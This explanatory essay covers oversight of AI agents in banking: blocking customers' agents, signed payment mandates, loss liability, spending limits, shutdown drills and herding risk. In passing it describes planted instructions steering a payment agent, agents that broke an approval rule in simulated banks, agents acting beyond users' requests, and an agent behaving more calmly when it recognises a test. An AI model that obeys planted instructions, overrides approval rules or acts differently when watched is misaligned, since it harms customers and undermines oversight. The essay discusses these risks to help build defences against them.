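In October the board called for firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported. Ordinary software can easily enforce a trigger such as "any payment to a new account", but "any unusual payment" requires a person or a system to recognise which payments are unusual.

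### Why banks block customers' agents

The agents discussed so far belong to the bank, but a customer may also give their own agent their bank password and ask it to pay bills or move savings. The bank then has no control over the agent's permissions and no access to its log.

In October 2026 several large US firms, including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab, said they were blocking third-party AI agents from accessing customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called these agents "just too risky", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Tolomia reported in July that JPMorgan planned to deploy its own agents, able to work for hours without human involvement, so the bank does not oppose agents in general.

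There is little evidence that customers' agents have misbehaved. Axios reported that some had tried to do things their users had not asked for. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the firm had seen no such case. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the number of blocked attempts was small.

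Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Wurster said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and controlling the experience is not a security measure. An agent that compares savings rates every night could cost a bank a lot of deposits. A regulator could test the banks' motives by asking whether they would admit an agent that met a published security standard, even if it belonged to a competitor.

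### Telling a customer's agent from a thief's

If a customer shares a password with an agent, the bank sees a program logging in with the right details. It sees the same thing if a thief gives a stolen password to a program, so checks for automation cannot tell the two cases apart.

Agent companies can sign their requests so that the bank knows which service sent them, which helps against crude imitations. But the bank needs to know who is giving the orders, and the signature doesn't show that. A thief can open an account with a genuine agent service and type in a customer's stolen password, and the service would sign the thief's requests too.

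In a better method, the customer first logs in to the bank directly, without the agent, then names the agent and chooses what it may do, such as read the balance and pay existing billers up to $200 a month. The bank then gives the agent its own access key, which works only for those actions and which the customer can cancel at any time. This lets the bank tell the agent's actions from the customer's, and the thief would first have to get through the bank's own login. Open banking in Britain has used a similar arrangement for ordinary apps since 2018.

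This still does not show that the agent is obeying the customer, because a planted instruction could steer an approved agent that holds a genuine key.

### How a signed payment mandate works

A payment mandate adds evidence of what the customer wanted. Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025, and card companies have developed related schemes. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 by Sunday. In outline, the process has six steps.

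1. The agent turns the request into conditions, here one pair of running shoes in size 9, at most $120, until Sunday.
2. The customer's phone displays the conditions. When the customer approves them with a fingerprint, the phone signs them with a secret key that the agent cannot read.
3. The agent chooses a shop, which signs an offer stating the item, the price and the account to be paid.
4. The agent sends the signed conditions and the signed offer with its request for payment.
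5. The payment company checks both signatures, compares the offer with the conditions, and confirms that the mandate has not expired and that nobody has used it before.
6. If everything matches, the payment goes through and the company keeps the signed documents with its record.

In Google's design, the card network and the bank receive a separate, shorter document. It records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, but doesn't list everything in the basket.

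If planted text leads the agent to try to buy a $900 watch, step 5 stops the payment, but if it leads the agent to buy badly made shoes from a dishonest shop for $119, every check succeeds. Looser conditions leave an attacker more room, and "buy whatever we need this month" would give almost no protection. The second step also depends on how attentive the customer is.

Mandates also protect only payments made through a system that checks them. Foveal Risk Advisory, responding to the Financial Stability Board, argues that the controls payment networks build for themselves leave a gap, and wants standards that apply whatever the payment method. Without them, an agent that cannot buy the watch by card might pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

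### Who bears the loss

US law protects consumers against unauthorised bank transfers and debit card payments. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days normally loses no more than $50. But if the customer gave someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A banking industry source made the same point about AI agents to Dunya News.

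| What happened | What the bank sees | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The customer told the agent to pay, and regrets it | The customer's password, used by software | The customer |
| A thief stole the password and used it with an agent | The same | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly |
| The customer shared the password and the agent overreached | The same | Probably the customer |
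| The customer shared the password and an outsider steered the agent | The same | Unsettled |

In the last row, the customer gave access to an agent, not to the thief who steered it. A court could treat the thief as the person who made the payment, or hold that the customer took the risk by sharing the password. The bank or the customer might also sue the agent's developer, which will probably try to limit such claims through its terms of service.

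British law leaves a similar gap. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into making a bank transfer. The rules were written for cases where the customer was deceived, and they do not clearly cover a fraudster who deceives the customer's agent into paying without the customer's knowledge.

Businesses have less protection. In the US, a company generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had both agreed to. If a hospital's accounts agent sent money to a thief, the hospital would probably bear the loss, because the order came from its own system with its own credentials.

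A signed mandate would help settle some of these disputes. If the agent paid $900 under a $120 mandate, the customer could prove that the payment went beyond the instruction, and the firm that let it through would struggle to explain why. But that proof helps the customer only if the law or a contract makes someone else pay.

### Limits and separation of duties

Suppose a British bank wants to use the payment-repair agent, with a limit of £10,000 on each payment. The limit says little about how much the bank could lose. A rough ceiling is:

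greatest loss = largest payment × payments per hour × copies of the agent × hours until it stops

If each agent can send one payment a minute, 20 copies are running, and staff need 45 minutes to notice and stop them, the copies could send up to £9 million. A combined limit of £500,000 an hour for all copies would reduce this to £500,000, or £1 million if the limit resets on the hour and the fault continues past the reset. The bank should therefore test the combined limit as well as the single one, by having several copies try to exceed it together just before and just after a reset.

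The limit must sit in software that the agent cannot change, unlike the approval rule that agents broke in Rupawalla's simulated banks.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both prepare a payment and release it. As described, the repair agent breaks this rule because it both finds the new account number and sends the money. JPMorganChase (2026), in its response to the Financial Stability Board, lists approval by two parties as an option for an agent's riskier actions. A second copy of the same model would be a poor second party, since it would share the first one's weaknesses. British banks already have a better check, a service that compares the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account. If the names do not match, a member of staff could phone the customer.

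To test whether the duties are separate, the bank would try to release a payment with the agent's login and to change an account number with the approver's login. Both attempts should fail. JPMorganChase also suggests looking at patterns in approvals and overrides, which can reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

### Replaying past cases

A bank has a large store of past cases with known results, which a hospital testing a new agent often lacks. The bank can run the agent on last year's failed payments in a copy of its systems, without sending any money, and check whether the agent's repairs would have sent each payment to the right place.

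Fraud is too rare for the replay alone to measure reliably how often the agent misses it. If one failed payment in 10,000 was an attempted fraud, a replay of 100,000 would contain about ten. An agent that caught all ten could still be missing up to 26% of frauds, at 95% confidence. As with the prescription agent, the bank would need to add several hundred invented cases, including some with planted instructions, and run each case more than once.

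Past results can also be wrong. If staff sent a payment to a fraudster and nobody complained, the replay will count the fraudster's account as the right answer. People who have not seen the agent's choices could recheck a sample of old cases to find out how common this is.

Replay works much less well for trading. An agent's orders would have changed prices and other traders' behaviour, and the stored prices do not include those reactions. A language model's training data may also cover the period being replayed. If a model trained in 2026 avoids losses in a replay of the March 2020 crash, it may be relying on accounts of the crash in that data. The fairest test period begins after the model's training data ends, although it may be short and calm.

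### Stopping the agent and replacing its supplier

EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Stopping a payment agent takes more than that, because it may hold several access keys and may have passed work to other agents. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the Financial Stability Board, says that in a real test the bank would set a maximum time between the decision to stop the agent and the full stop, cancel all keys, open sessions and helper agents' access, and repeat the exercise regularly.

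In a drill, staff might order the agent's shutdown at 11:00 on an ordinary working day. If the agent stops replying at 11:01 but its key for the payment system works until noon, the bank has not stopped it by 11:01. The bank should time the shutdown up to the last payment that leaves, not up to when the screen shows "stopped". Staff then have to find out which payments went out, which did not and which went out twice.

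Stephen T cites a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company. About 34% said their institution was least prepared for shutting down an AI system, and 38% said it was least prepared for reporting an AI failure to regulators. These answers are relative, so a bank could give either one and still be fairly well prepared, but they do suggest that few banks had practised either.

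Stopping the agent can also cause harm if the payments it was repairing include wages. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 repairs a day and a person needs six minutes for each. Doing the work by hand would take 500 hours a day, or about 67 staff each working seven and a half hours. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs may have a plan for manual repairs, but it no longer has the staff to carry it out. OSFI advises testing such fallbacks, and the bank could do this by switching the agent off for a day and counting the payments still waiting that evening.

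Leaving a vendor takes longer than stopping an agent. US examiners have asked banks how they would separate themselves from a vendor whose system had been compromised. To show that it could switch, a bank would test a second model on the same cases with the same pass marks, and check that it can take its logs with it. Keeping a second vendor ready costs money, and the bank has to test both whenever either changes. JPMorganChase points out that banks also depend on what vendors choose to disclose, and asks policymakers to set minimum controls for vendors. Those controls would move some of the cost from banks to vendors, but banks still couldn't test anything vendors don't let them see.

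### Many agents and the same shock

An agent that passes all of these tests at its own bank can still do damage when other banks' agents act the same way. Holding back cash during a shortage, as the agent in the Bank of Canada study did, is prudent for one bank. But if every bank's agent did it at once, each bank would be waiting for money from the others, and payments could stall across the system.

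Customers' agents could cause faster bank runs. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. Most decided for themselves after hearing from one another. If 50,000 customers of a smaller bank each had £8,000 there and used the same agent service, one false report could lead the agents to withdraw £400 million within minutes.

Existing tests do not cover this. European firms must check that their trading systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, but each firm tests only its own system. AIUC suggests that authorities count how many institutions use a common model, platform or data source. Authorities would then know which ones to examine, but not how the agents that rely on them would behave.

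A supervisor could test whether agents from several banks react alike by connecting them to one simulated market and giving them all the same bad news. It would run the scenario with identical agents, then with the same model under different instructions, then with different models, and finally with older trading programs for comparison. Each time, it would measure how many agents act in the same direction within a minute, how far prices fall and whether trading recovers. The supervisor could also test the effect of a pause in trading. In the 2010 crash, the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

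The results would depend on how well the simulation matched real traders, and an agent that recognised a test might behave more calmly than it would with real money. The exercise could show that a group of agents is dangerous, but not that it is safe. No single bank can run the exercise, because none has access to its competitors' agents.

### Do agents need their own rules?

JPMorganChase says that using existing risk frameworks, and adapting them where agents differ, has worked best. This argument has some force, because a wrong payment is the same problem whether a person or an agent makes it, and banks already have rules on fraud, suppliers, outages and customers' rights. Separate rules for agents would need a definition of an agent, and firms would then design products to fall outside it. Detailed requirements could also lock in today's methods while the technology is changing every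 few months. The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

The opposing view is that the old rules don't fit agents because they assumed individual models, each with a named owner and an independent checker. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes the 2011 guidance this way. It accepts that the guidance did not suit language models, but objects that regulators stopped applying it to them without providing a replacement. Ramasamy S, another respondent to the Financial Stability Board, sees the risk in the hand-offs between agents, where information and responsibility get lost. For example, a bank could approve each agent separately without examining what happens when one gives another wrong information.

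JPMorganChase's own list partly supports the critics. It includes records showing who authorised each important action and how that authority changed as it passed from agent to agent. The bank also says many such practices are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. If the existing frameworks clearly required these practices, more firms would presumably follow them already.

As a middle course, AIUC proposes a short annex that explains how the general practices apply to agents but creates no new legal duties. This would help examiners and cost little, but it would not be enough for customers' agents, because guidance on good practice cannot settle whether a bank must refund someone whose agent followed a thief's instructions. Until a legislature or a court settles that, banks have a good reason to keep blocking agents they do not control.

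For the bank's own agents, the strongest case is for a new rule on records. Market rules already require a broker to keep the order, and a modest extension would require it to also keep the instruction and outside material that led to the order. Firms would have to store more data, some of it confidential. Regulators accepted a similar burden after they spent months trying to explain the minutes-long market crash of 2010.
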